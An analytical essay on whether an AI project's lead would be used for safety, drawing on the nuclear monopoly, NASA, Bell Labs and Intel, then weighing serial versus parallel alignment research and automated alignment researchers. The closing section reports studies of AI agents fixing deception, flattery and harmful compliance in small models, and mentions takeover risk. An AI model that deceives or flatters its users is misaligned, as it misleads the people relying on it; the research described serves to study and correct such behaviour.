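These cases are famous and well documented, not randomly sampled, so they can show what organisations sometimes do without a rival but not how often they do it. They differ in how much authority outsiders had over the leader, and each differs from an AI project in a way that limits the comparison.

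| Holder of the lead | Years without a close rival | Main weakness as a guide to AI |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons programme | 1945–1949 | A hostile government was trying to catch up throughout |
| NASA, in flights to the Moon | From 1969 | There was little money or power to gain by going on |
| Bell System | 1925–1984 | Its technology was not dangerous, and regulators set its prices |
| Intel, in processors for PCs and servers | About 2011–2017 | It still had strong rivals in phone chips |

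The nuclear case deserves the most attention because the technology was dangerous and officials seriously considered handing it to an international body. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, warn that it is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions rather than relying on the outcome. They also point out that private companies lead AI development, and that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

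### The bomb project after Germany dropped out

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the head of the Allied mission investigating the German programme had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to build one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The project carried on at full speed, and its aim gradually shifted from deterring Germany to using the bomb first, against Japan.

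The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because his reason for taking part had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that others stayed most often because they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues could not debate them.

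When Germany was defeated, the United States was still fighting Japan, so the Manhattan Project remained under wartime pressure. Its continuation still shows that a project can outlive the rival that justified it, because by then it has staff, money and new reasons to continue. This gives some support to Hadshar and Davidson's worry that a project founded to beat China would be hard to pause.

### The plan to give up the monopoly

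In September 1944, two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told the Secretary of War that the American and British atomic lead would last three or four years at most. They said security would then depend on international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their estimate was nearly right, as the first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

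But little detailed planning followed. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this largely to the secrecy around the bomb and partly to the many other problems officials faced as the war ended. Serious work on international control began only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a government committee and its scientific advisers completed in March 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed something very like a single project, in which an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium mines and run every atomic activity that could lead to weapons. Countries could still operate ordinary power reactors. The authority would spread its plants over many countries so that no country would have an overwhelming advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

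The advisers hoped that additives would make reactor fuel useless for bombs, but this later proved unworkable. They also left open when the United States would stop making bombs and what would happen to the ones it already had.

President Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who made it tougher. Punishment for countries that broke the rules would be certain, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto it. Inspectors would begin by surveying Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. The Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

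Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate proposed that countries ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position in the next six months. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on 31 December, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

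Better preparation would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin was already committed to a Soviet bomb and would not have admitted inspectors. They also conclude that American officials had given up hope by mid-1946 and were negotiating mainly for propaganda. If so, the United States seriously pursued international control for less than one year of its four-year monopoly.

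The Soviet Union had little reason to accept a plan that required it to reveal its secrets first and let the United States withdraw at any stage before the last. A proposal for an AI project could avoid this problem by agreeing on the stages before anyone has the dangerous technology.

### What else Americans hoped for

Some officials expected the monopoly to give them power over Soviet behaviour. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought the United States could trade atomic information for political freedoms inside the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took a hard line at first but turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate. In 1947 the first Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, called the period before any rival could attack with such weapons "our years of opportunity".

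Others wanted to use force before the American atomic monopoly ended. In 1949, the military writer George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Several generals favoured preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening it.

Truman's government never used its atomic monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, the army had sent most of its soldiers home, and planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. A strike would probably have led to a general war in which Soviet forces occupied much of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe add that American officials expected the monopoly to last for years, so they saw less need to act and could keep postponing a decision about how to use it.

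The United States also had very few bombs, according to the yearly totals in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 |

Other counts are higher. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 6 for 1945, 32 for 1947 and 235 for 1949. It also shows production staying slow for two years and then rising steeply, well before the Soviet test.

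This slow start happened because many scientists had left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos after the war and the reactors that made plutonium had technical problems, not because of a policy of restraint. Secrecy hid how few bombs there were from people who needed to know. In January 1946 military planners assumed they could use 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947. Officials who believed the arsenal was already large had less reason to ask whether they should build a large one.

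### How long officials thought the lead would last

Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them through the records of the CIA's estimates office.

| Date of forecast | When officials expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
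| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. In a paper issued on 20 September, the CIA's analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date because they did not know what the air force had found.

Western analysts' main mistake was to rely too much on one bottleneck, the supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. Western governments had bought up most of the high-grade ore elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment, so analysts believed the Soviet programme was contained. They then assumed the rest of the work would take about as long as it had taken the Americans.

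A source inside a German chemical plant gave the analysts good reason to doubt this. In early 1947, the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts trusted the geological surveys instead. They also made too little allowance for spying, which saved the Soviet programme a year or two, according to a collection of declassified documents edited by Burr (2009).

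An AI project that estimated its lead from rivals' chips could make the same mistake if the rivals had stolen its methods or found better ones. It would then think it had years left for safety work when it had only months.

The government did spend part of the four years on detection. In September 1947, General Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, told the air force to build a system to detect foreign atomic tests, and an interim network was in regular use by spring 1949. On 3 September, an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused all 111 of the network's earlier alerts.

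This was a rare effort at control that worked, and it was ready only a few months before it was needed. Many officials had opposed it because they thought a Soviet test was years away.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Physicists had considered a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, during the war, but the United States gave it little priority while it had the monopoly. This is probably the best evidence from the nuclear case that a lead can slow dangerous research. But nobody had ordered a pause. Staff were scarce, and there was no workable design until 1951. The government therefore got several years of delay without having decided how to use them.

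The delay ended soon after the Soviet test. Scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American programme, opposed the hydrogen bomb. Oxford University Press recounts on its blog that they objected that it represented a policy of "exterminating civilian populations", and that the commission voted three to two against it. The military chiefs wanted to go ahead. Truman announced on 31 January 1950, four months after making the Soviet test public, that work on the bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

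The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. Herbert York, who had run a weapons laboratory, concluded decades later in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right. The three years between the tests suggest that Truman could have waited longer, though he could not have known this in 1950. The Soviet programme might also have moved at a different pace if the American one had stopped.

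The U.S. nuclear stockpile grew from 299 weapons in 1950 to 1,169 in 1953 and 22,229 in 1961. It peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Soviet leaders kept their first nuclear test secret partly because they feared that the United States would speed up if it knew.

Losing the monopoly therefore quickly made the United States less cautious. If an AI project reacted to a rival in the same way, it would lose any time it had not yet spent on safety.

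### NASA after the Moon landing

The United States won the race to the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972. NASA landed five more crews, the last in December 1972, and cancelled three other missions. After a joint flight with the Soviet Union in July 1975, no American went into space until the Space Shuttle flew in April 1981.

After winning the race to the Moon, the United States mostly let its space program shrink. NASA's share of federal spending fell from a peak of about 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% by 1975. Winning cannot fully explain the cuts, because they began three years before the landing, when the Vietnam War was taking more money and NASA had finished building most of what it needed. But after the landing, few politicians saw a reason to reverse them.

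NASA was not always more careful without a race. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, it flew no crew for about 21 months while engineers redesigned the capsule, even though President Kennedy's deadline for landing on the Moon was less than three years away. In January 1986, long after the race was over, managers launched the shuttle Challenger against the advice of engineers who feared that cold weather would damage its seals. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The pressure to launch came largely from NASA's own promises about how often the shuttle would fly.

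An AI project could create similar pressure by promising its members new products every year. The members are much less likely to lose interest in AI than politicians were to lose interest in the Moon, because stronger AI would keep bringing them money and military power.

### The Bell System's research laboratory

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network until a court settlement broke it up in 1984. Its research arm, Bell Labs, opened in 1925. Regulators limited AT&T's profits but let it recover research costs through telephone charges, so managers could fund work that might take decades to pay off.

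The Bell System put much of the slack from its telephone monopoly into careful long-term research. Staff at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 and the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of information there in 1948. Bell's engineers also planned for the long term. The first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened in 1956, depended on seabed amplifiers designed to work for 20 years without repair, and it stayed in service for 22 years.

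AT&T had strong reasons to build its equipment well. It would own the equipment for decades and pay for every failure, and regulators expected reliable service. It was less willing to support new technology that threatened its business. In the 1930s managers shelved a working answering machine because they feared that recordings would make people use the telephone less. AT&T also resisted other firms connecting their own devices to its network, until regulators overruled it in 1968.

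Government pressure also affected what AT&T did with its research. To settle an antitrust case in 1956, the company agreed to license nearly 8,000 existing patents without charge and to stay out of most other industries. So the best example of a monopolist doing long-term research is also the one the government supervised most closely. It is only one laboratory, and nobody knows how much of the same research competing firms would have done.

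### Intel's years of weak competition

Intel makes the processors in most PCs and servers. Its only serious rival in that market, AMD, released a disappointing new design in 2011 and did not recover until March 2017. In between, Intel kept about 60 cents of every dollar of sales after manufacturing costs. In 2011 it spent about $14 billion buying back its own shares and $8.4 billion on research and development. From 2007 until late 2017, its mainstream desktop processors had no more than four cores, the units that do the calculations. Intel released six-core versions within months of AMD's return.

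But Intel kept investing, and its research budget rose to almost $13 billion in 2016. Its engineers set very ambitious targets for the next manufacturing process, which was due in 2016 but did not reach large-scale production until 2019. By then the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had overtaken Intel. Intel's slack therefore went into profit and expensive research that produced results late, and the company began to decline.

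Intel also didn't use its years with little competition to search thoroughly for old faults. In January 2018, researchers from Google and several universities disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs read protected memory on nearly every Intel processor sold since 1995. Competition would not necessarily have helped, since AMD's chips had a related weakness that was also undiscovered. Intel's customers wanted speed, and no regulator required the company to look for such flaws. An AI developer with a comfortable lead could similarly spend heavily on research and still leave dangerous faults undiscovered.

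### Gwern's question to people who want to win

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, as reported in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In a reply, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen accepts that the United States would probably reach AGI first, perhaps a year or two before China, but asks what it would do next. Gwern argues that American success would show other countries that AGI was possible and give them a strong reason to build their own.

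Gwern lists several ways the winner could use its lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects by hacking, seek a UN ban and bomb those who broke it, sell China access to its AI, or simply enjoy a year of fast economic growth. Anyone who chooses one of these should explain why a government would really do it instead of something easier. Gwern also rejects asking the AGI for a plan, because its plan might contain only the options that people had already refused to consider.

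The American experience after 1945 supports the challenge. The United States had similar options and twice as long to choose between them. Its leaders would not attack and could not agree on terms for sharing control. They tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium, which slowed its bomb programme but did not stop it, and otherwise let their monopoly lapse. An American lead of a few months over China, as Parrack estimates for 2026, would leave even less time to improvise.

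Larks (2024) reposted the challenge on a forum in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Commenters there disputed Gwern's claim that China was not racing, but none answered the main question. Race advocates have a partial answer. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, published earlier that year as part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that every month of lead matters for safety because a developer in a close race does not have time to be careful. His argument gives a use for a lead, but it does not guarantee that anyone would use it that way or explain what happens when the lead ends.

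Supporters of a single project have a better reply, which is that none of the four organisations had a settled plan to be cautious when it gained its lead, and no binding rule required the American government, NASA or Intel to slow down. MacAskill's draft treaty and Plan A are attempts to write such rules in advance. A treaty could require the project to stop when its models fail a safety test, reserve chips for alignment research, and specify what members will do if an outsider is close to catching up. If its rules held, the project would face a different choice from Truman's in 1949, when no such rules bound him and a rival had just caught up.

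The reply is sound but incomplete, because a rule binds a project only if somebody can enforce it. The Atomic Energy Commission voted against the hydrogen bomb, but Truman was free to overrule it. AT&T obeyed regulators and courts because they could cut its income or break it up. Nobody has that kind of power to enforce an AI company's promise to use its lead for safety, and a treaty that let its largest member suspend the safety rules in an emergency would be only slightly more enforceable. A lead gives its holder time to be cautious, but the holder may use that time for something else unless someone with the power to stop the work is obliged to insist on caution.

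## Whether alignment progress depends on years or on the number of researchers

If a project goes slowly and its leaders give the extra time to alignment research, the value of that time depends on whether hiring more researchers could have produced the same progress. If a thousand researchers can do in one year what a hundred do in ten, a government that wants more alignment work can hire people instead of slowing AI down. If they can't, more funding won't make up for lost years, and a large share of the delay becomes useful time.

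### Soares's argument for serial time

In 2022, MIRI's Nate Soares made an influential case that some alignment research depends on years. He distinguished parallel work, which more people can finish sooner, from work that needs serial time because each step has to wait for the one before it. Soares was answering researchers who defended work that made AI more capable on the grounds that it helped alignment even more. He thought they were giving up serial time, which was scarcer than what they gained.

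In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Different people can work on the four pieces at the same time, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years.

In a hypothetical case, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years of work. Of these, 900 can be divided among any number of people, and the other 100 are four pieces that each take one person 25 years. Ten people would need a century to finish everything. Forty could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Ten thousand would also need 25 years, because the long pieces can't be split, and nearly all of the researchers would have nothing to do. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it completes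 all 900 years of divisible work, because AGI would arrive a year before the long pieces could be finished.

If the model's numbers are exactly right, short slowdowns are worthless. If dangerous AI is ten years away and the serial work takes 25, a ten-year delay still leaves researchers five years short, while a 15-year delay is just enough. But nobody knows the real numbers, so short delays have some value. If the serial work is equally likely to take any length of time from zero to 50 years, each extra year adds two percentage points to the chance of finishing in time.

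Soares thinks the most serial work is theoretical, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He thinks that observing how today's models behave is much easier to divide among researchers, and that enough researchers with good tools might come to understand what goes on inside an artificial mind.

His evidence comes from the history of science. He doubts that anyone could have produced Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. He adds that fields often begin with subtly wrong ideas, and that a new generation has to grow up with them before somebody knows them well enough to see what is wrong. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argues, five years won't be enough, however large the field becomes.

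These examples are ambiguous. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, and a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, helped him find the geometry he needed. That suggests steps of about a decade, which the right collaborator can shorten. But Grossmann could help only because Bernhard Riemann had laid the foundations of that geometry in 1854, so the whole chain took about 60 years. Soares also picked discoveries famous for deep individual insight. A fairer test would list important discoveries first and then check how many needed long stretches of serial work.

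### Researchers who do not stack

In 2023 Soares added a second argument, that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Researchers stack, in his terms, if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He observed that each new researcher who is able to set a direction sets a new one. He saw no synergy between the research of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and that of Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, and adding a third or fourth such person did not speed up the others. Good assistants and support staff might make one of them twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways to get lead researchers to work in the same direction, and all of them failed.

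He illustrates this with what he calls a crappy toy model, in which every research direction would succeed after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first person starts, no matter how many others join.

Readers objected to the fixed 30 years. If a direction could instead succeed at any moment, with an average wait of 30 years, the first success among n independent directions would come after 30/n years on average, or three years with ten directions. Researchers who each pursued a separate direction would then do as well as researchers whose efforts add up perfectly. Another reader pointed out that this objection is much weaker if every direction needs some minimum time. For example, if each direction takes 20 years plus a random wait that averages ten, the first success comes after an average of 21 years with ten directions and 20.1 years with a hundred.

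Many research directions may also never succeed, in which case extra researchers improve the odds that at least one does. In the forum discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, one contributor suggests setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams and expecting perhaps 1% of them to succeed. If each of a hundred teams independently has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The true chance is probably lower, because teams that share the same assumptions tend to fail together. Someone would also have to recognise which team was right, and a wrong answer to the alignment problem may look convincing until a dangerous system exists.

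Hiring more researchers can therefore replace some years by making it more likely that someone is already working on an approach that takes less time, but it cannot reduce the time a given approach takes.

The field's habits may be part of the problem. One reader of Soares's essay noted that academic journals usually force researchers to build on earlier work, while the online forums where much alignment theory appears give more credit for inventing one's own framework. If so, better institutions would help researchers combine their efforts. Soares's observation is also a few years old and describes people who set research agendas, mostly theoretical ones. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on large models, which Soares considers easier to divide among researchers.

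### How many people equal a year

Economists have an equation for this trade-off, which Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among researchers. At λ = 1, doubling their number doubles the speed of progress, and λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if they find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones.

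With a constant staff, the time T needed to get from one level of knowledge to another follows from moving every A to the same side:

L^λ × T = (1/δ) ∫ A^(−φ) dA

The right-hand side depends only on the starting point, the target and the two constants. A negative φ can make the target very hard to reach, but only λ affects the trade-off between people and time. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Matching the effect of doubling the time would take four times the staff.

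| λ | Output after doubling staff | Staff needed to match twice the time | Staff needed to do 25 years' work in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 8.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times | 25 times |
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 16 times | 625 times |

A small field can grow 25-fold if governments or companies pay for it, but 625-fold growth would require more qualified people than exist. The case for delay rather than more hiring therefore depends heavily on λ, and the evidence about λ is poor. Growth economists often just assume a value between 0.5 and 1. Greenblatt's model of capabilities research, described earlier, uses 0.55 for labour.

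Estimating λ is difficult because the number of researchers and the difficulty of the remaining problems usually rise together, so either could be the cause when progress per researcher falls. It is harder still for alignment because the field is young and its staff has changed quickly. Economists studying farming or chips can use crop yields or transistor counts for A, but nobody agrees on how to measure alignment's output. An estimate from an old, well-measured industry may also be far off for a field that is still working out its basic concepts.

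The equation may also fail when the number of researchers becomes very large. It implies that enough researchers can produce any speed of progress, which Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, finds implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell proposes that the tools and organisation available for dividing the work and combining the results limit how many researchers can usefully work at once.

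Soares's toy model is an extreme case in which the ceiling never rises. Trammell expects it to rise as people find better ways to coordinate, although raising it is a research problem too. He writes that how well AI research can be divided among workers has "barely been studied", and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. This experiment could measure λ for engineering tasks, but it would reveal much less about the search for new concepts, which is the work Soares worries about.

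### Work that has to start early

Even where extra researchers could replace extra years, recruiting and training them takes years. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord considered which efforts lose most by waiting. He argued that research on a specific danger is often better done late, because somebody who starts decades ahead may pick the wrong danger or approach, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that such early research was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

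Other kinds of work are more useful if done early. A wrong course is easier to correct before people have gone far along it. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they happen sooner. The number of recruits can grow exponentially for a while, since recruits bring in others, and Ord guessed that an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in order, with each step finished before the next can start.

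Ord was least certain about this last reason, which is the one Soares relies on. The business examples he knew involved only a couple of years, and he could not tell how far in advance deep research would have to begin.

He was writing when surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. His reasons to postpone specific research are far weaker now that researchers can examine systems similar to the ones they fear. His reasons to start some things early still matter for planning a slowdown. If governments delayed AI by three years but funded new research groups only in the second year, many of the people those groups trained would not be ready until the delay had ended. An announced delay is also more useful than an accidental one of the same length, because few researchers would begin a ten-year programme if they expected dangerous AI in two years, even if they turned out to have ten.

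### Whether alignment divides less well than AI development

Yudkowsky made an early version of the serial argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), where FAI stands for friendly AI. He suggested that developers could build unsafe AI by combining many separately developed pieces, whereas safe AI would need more insights that build on one another. A richer world would put more people to work on both, but this would speed up unsafe AI more, so he thought slower economic growth might be good news.

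In the discussion that followed, Christiano replied that the argument depended on at least five claims, one of which was that safety work is harder than other AI work mainly because of its serial depth. He gave each claim a probability of at most one half, and all five together less than 1%. He also compared the argument to saying that adding people to a dam project would make the builders less likely to understand the dam, because somebody would stumble on a crude way to build it first. Yudkowsky answered that any argument looks improbable once it is split into enough steps. He put the odds that safety work is harder to divide among researchers than other AI work at between two to one and four to one.

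Christiano's doubt about serial depth seems reasonable, since neither of them had data. But his 1% figure concerned a small change in the growth of the whole economy, which would affect safety research as well, so it does not apply to a slowdown of AI. A compute cap that slows AI development but does not restrict alignment researchers gives them more time, even if both kinds of work can be divided among researchers equally well. Whether one kind divides better than the other matters more for measures that hold back both, such as a general cut in funding for AI research.

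Even then, slowing down could help by leaving more time to shift effort toward safety. Wei Dai, another participant, imagined that unsafe AI needs 1,000 units of work and safe AI needs 2,000, while people currently put ten units a year into unsafe AI and one into safe AI. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Either way, safety researchers have done only about 100 of their 2,000 units by then. But without growth, there would be about 65 more years in which somebody might change the ratio, for instance by persuading many more people to work on safety. Yudkowsky noted that the community concerned about safety was growing faster than the economy, so it would gain from the extra years.

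Christiano has since given a different reason to doubt the value of early years. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), about the human-feedback training he helped develop, he writes that he expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems much closer to posing a risk. He argues that only such systems would show interesting forms of deception to study. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares older models to bacteria.

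Soares anticipated this reply and accepts, for the sake of argument, that far more researchers would work on alignment once they had a misaligned mind to study. But he expects only a handful of years to remain by then, too few for serial work that takes decades. The two views are compatible. If researchers need advanced models and then ten years of serial work, a delay is very valuable, but only after those models exist.

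### How many years each camp wants

The proposals for slowing down differ partly because their supporters want different amounts of time. Amodei wants safety work to keep up and would consider an extra year or two a great gain. The AI Futures Project wants many years, and MIRI expects the world to need decades.

MIRI (2025) wrote that if a single project developed frontier AI under tight international controls, with a ban everywhere else, the most likely outcome by far would be that everyone dies. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely and that bringing experts together would not create it, just as an international team of alchemists could not turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist could.

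Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the project's future leaders. A director would have to refuse thousands of proposals for "what would likely be decades", while scientists promised a cure for cancer if the rules were relaxed a little. They cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident and the loss of the shuttle Challenger the same year as evidence. In each case, they write, officials had put off the test or the launch three times and found a fourth delay too embarrassing.

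The pattern is weak evidence, because it comes from two disasters that Yudkowsky and Soares picked for their outcome. NASA had postponed the shuttle flight before Challenger's more often than Challenger's, and the earlier flight landed safely. The worry about leaders is still plausible, though an outside body with the power to refuse approval could address it. If the alchemist argument is correct, even a perfectly governed project would fail, because it would have nothing safe to approve.

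MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls a halt the only acceptable way to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, and they recommend investing in ways to make adult humans more intelligent. The decades of a halt would therefore partly serve to produce better researchers, and more researchers of today's ability would be a poor substitute.

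The camps disagree mainly about what kind of problem alignment is. Amodei's position makes sense if alignment is mostly engineering. In that case, researchers can test a method on today's models, fix what fails and apply the result to slightly stronger ones. Each step is short, many teams can work at once, and an extra year produces a lot. MIRI assumes that the right theory does not exist yet and that the current way of building AI is very likely to produce systems with the wrong goals. If so, experiments on weaker systems would yield methods that fail on stronger ones, and running more experiments would not supply the missing theory.

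A defender of Soares's argument said that a field can put enormous numbers of engineers to work in parallel once it knows in principle how to solve its problem, but that alignment had not reached that stage. Plan A's slow, staged advance suits an intermediate view, that today's methods can be made to work but each stage needs much more checking than a race allows.

The comparison to alchemists illustrates MIRI's assumption but doesn't support it. Chemistry could not turn lead into gold, but people disagree about whether machine learning is similarly unable to solve alignment. Progress on current models doesn't settle this either, because MIRI's prediction is about systems that nobody has built.

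The assumption matters a lot when a monopoly is short. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls quickly, a project might have three years. That is more than Amodei asks for, but about an eighth of one of Soares's 25-year pieces.

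## Whether AI researchers remove the need for calendar time

Soares's 25 years are years of human thought. An AI system that did the same thinking 30 times as fast would finish in ten months. If AI systems can do most alignment research, with people setting the direction and checking the results, even a three-year monopoly might be long enough. Jan Leike of Anthropic argues in *Alignment is not solved* that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability could too, and that such a researcher is now in sight.

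### The bottleneck calculation

AI speeds up only the steps that AI performs. Suppose a fifth of the 25 years consists of waiting for people to check something or for a training run to end. Those five years still take five years. The other 20 shrink to eight months, so the total is about 5.7 years. In general:

time needed = human years × (w + (1 − w) / s)

Here w is the share of the work that has to wait, and s is the speed of the AI researchers relative to people. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

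| Share that must wait | 10 times human speed | 30 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| 5% | 3.6 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 5.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 50% | 13.8 years | 12.9 years | 12.6 years |

When waiting makes up 20% of the work, speeding up AI researchers from 30 to 100 times human speed saves only about half a year, while cutting the waiting to 5% saves more than three and a half years.

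Nobody has measured w for alignment research, but some steps look hard to speed up. Certain faults may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and researchers may need many such runs to study them. Other faults may appear only after release, as people come to rely on a system and give it more to do. People also have to agree on what would count as success and then check the results.

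Developers could cut the waiting by checking less, for example by letting AI researchers carry on while people review the finished work and step in only when they find a problem. But if a reviewer takes a month to find a mistake, AI researchers working at 30 times human speed will have built the equivalent of two and a half years of human work on top of it.

### What automated researchers had achieved by late 2026

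The best evidence comes from two Anthropic studies. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples and makes mistakes. The task is to train a stronger model on those labels so that it performs as well as if they had all been correct. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it fully reaches that goal.

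Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Much of this speed came from running nine agents at once, day and night, so the result is weak evidence of how much agents would speed up serial work. A single training run took up to two hours, and only 60 runs of that length fit back to back in five days, however fast an agent thinks.

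The agents' methods did not always work in other settings. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that had succeeded on chat data to mathematics and coding. One worked on both, while the other failed on coding. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training. It gained half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they set up this last test badly, but have not shown it.

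The second study had broader aims and better results. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 agents could fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

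Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks probably mattered, because agents that optimised for only one found no methods that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for a fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The check on general abilities was also loose. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but still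 passed because drops of that size were within the margin of error.

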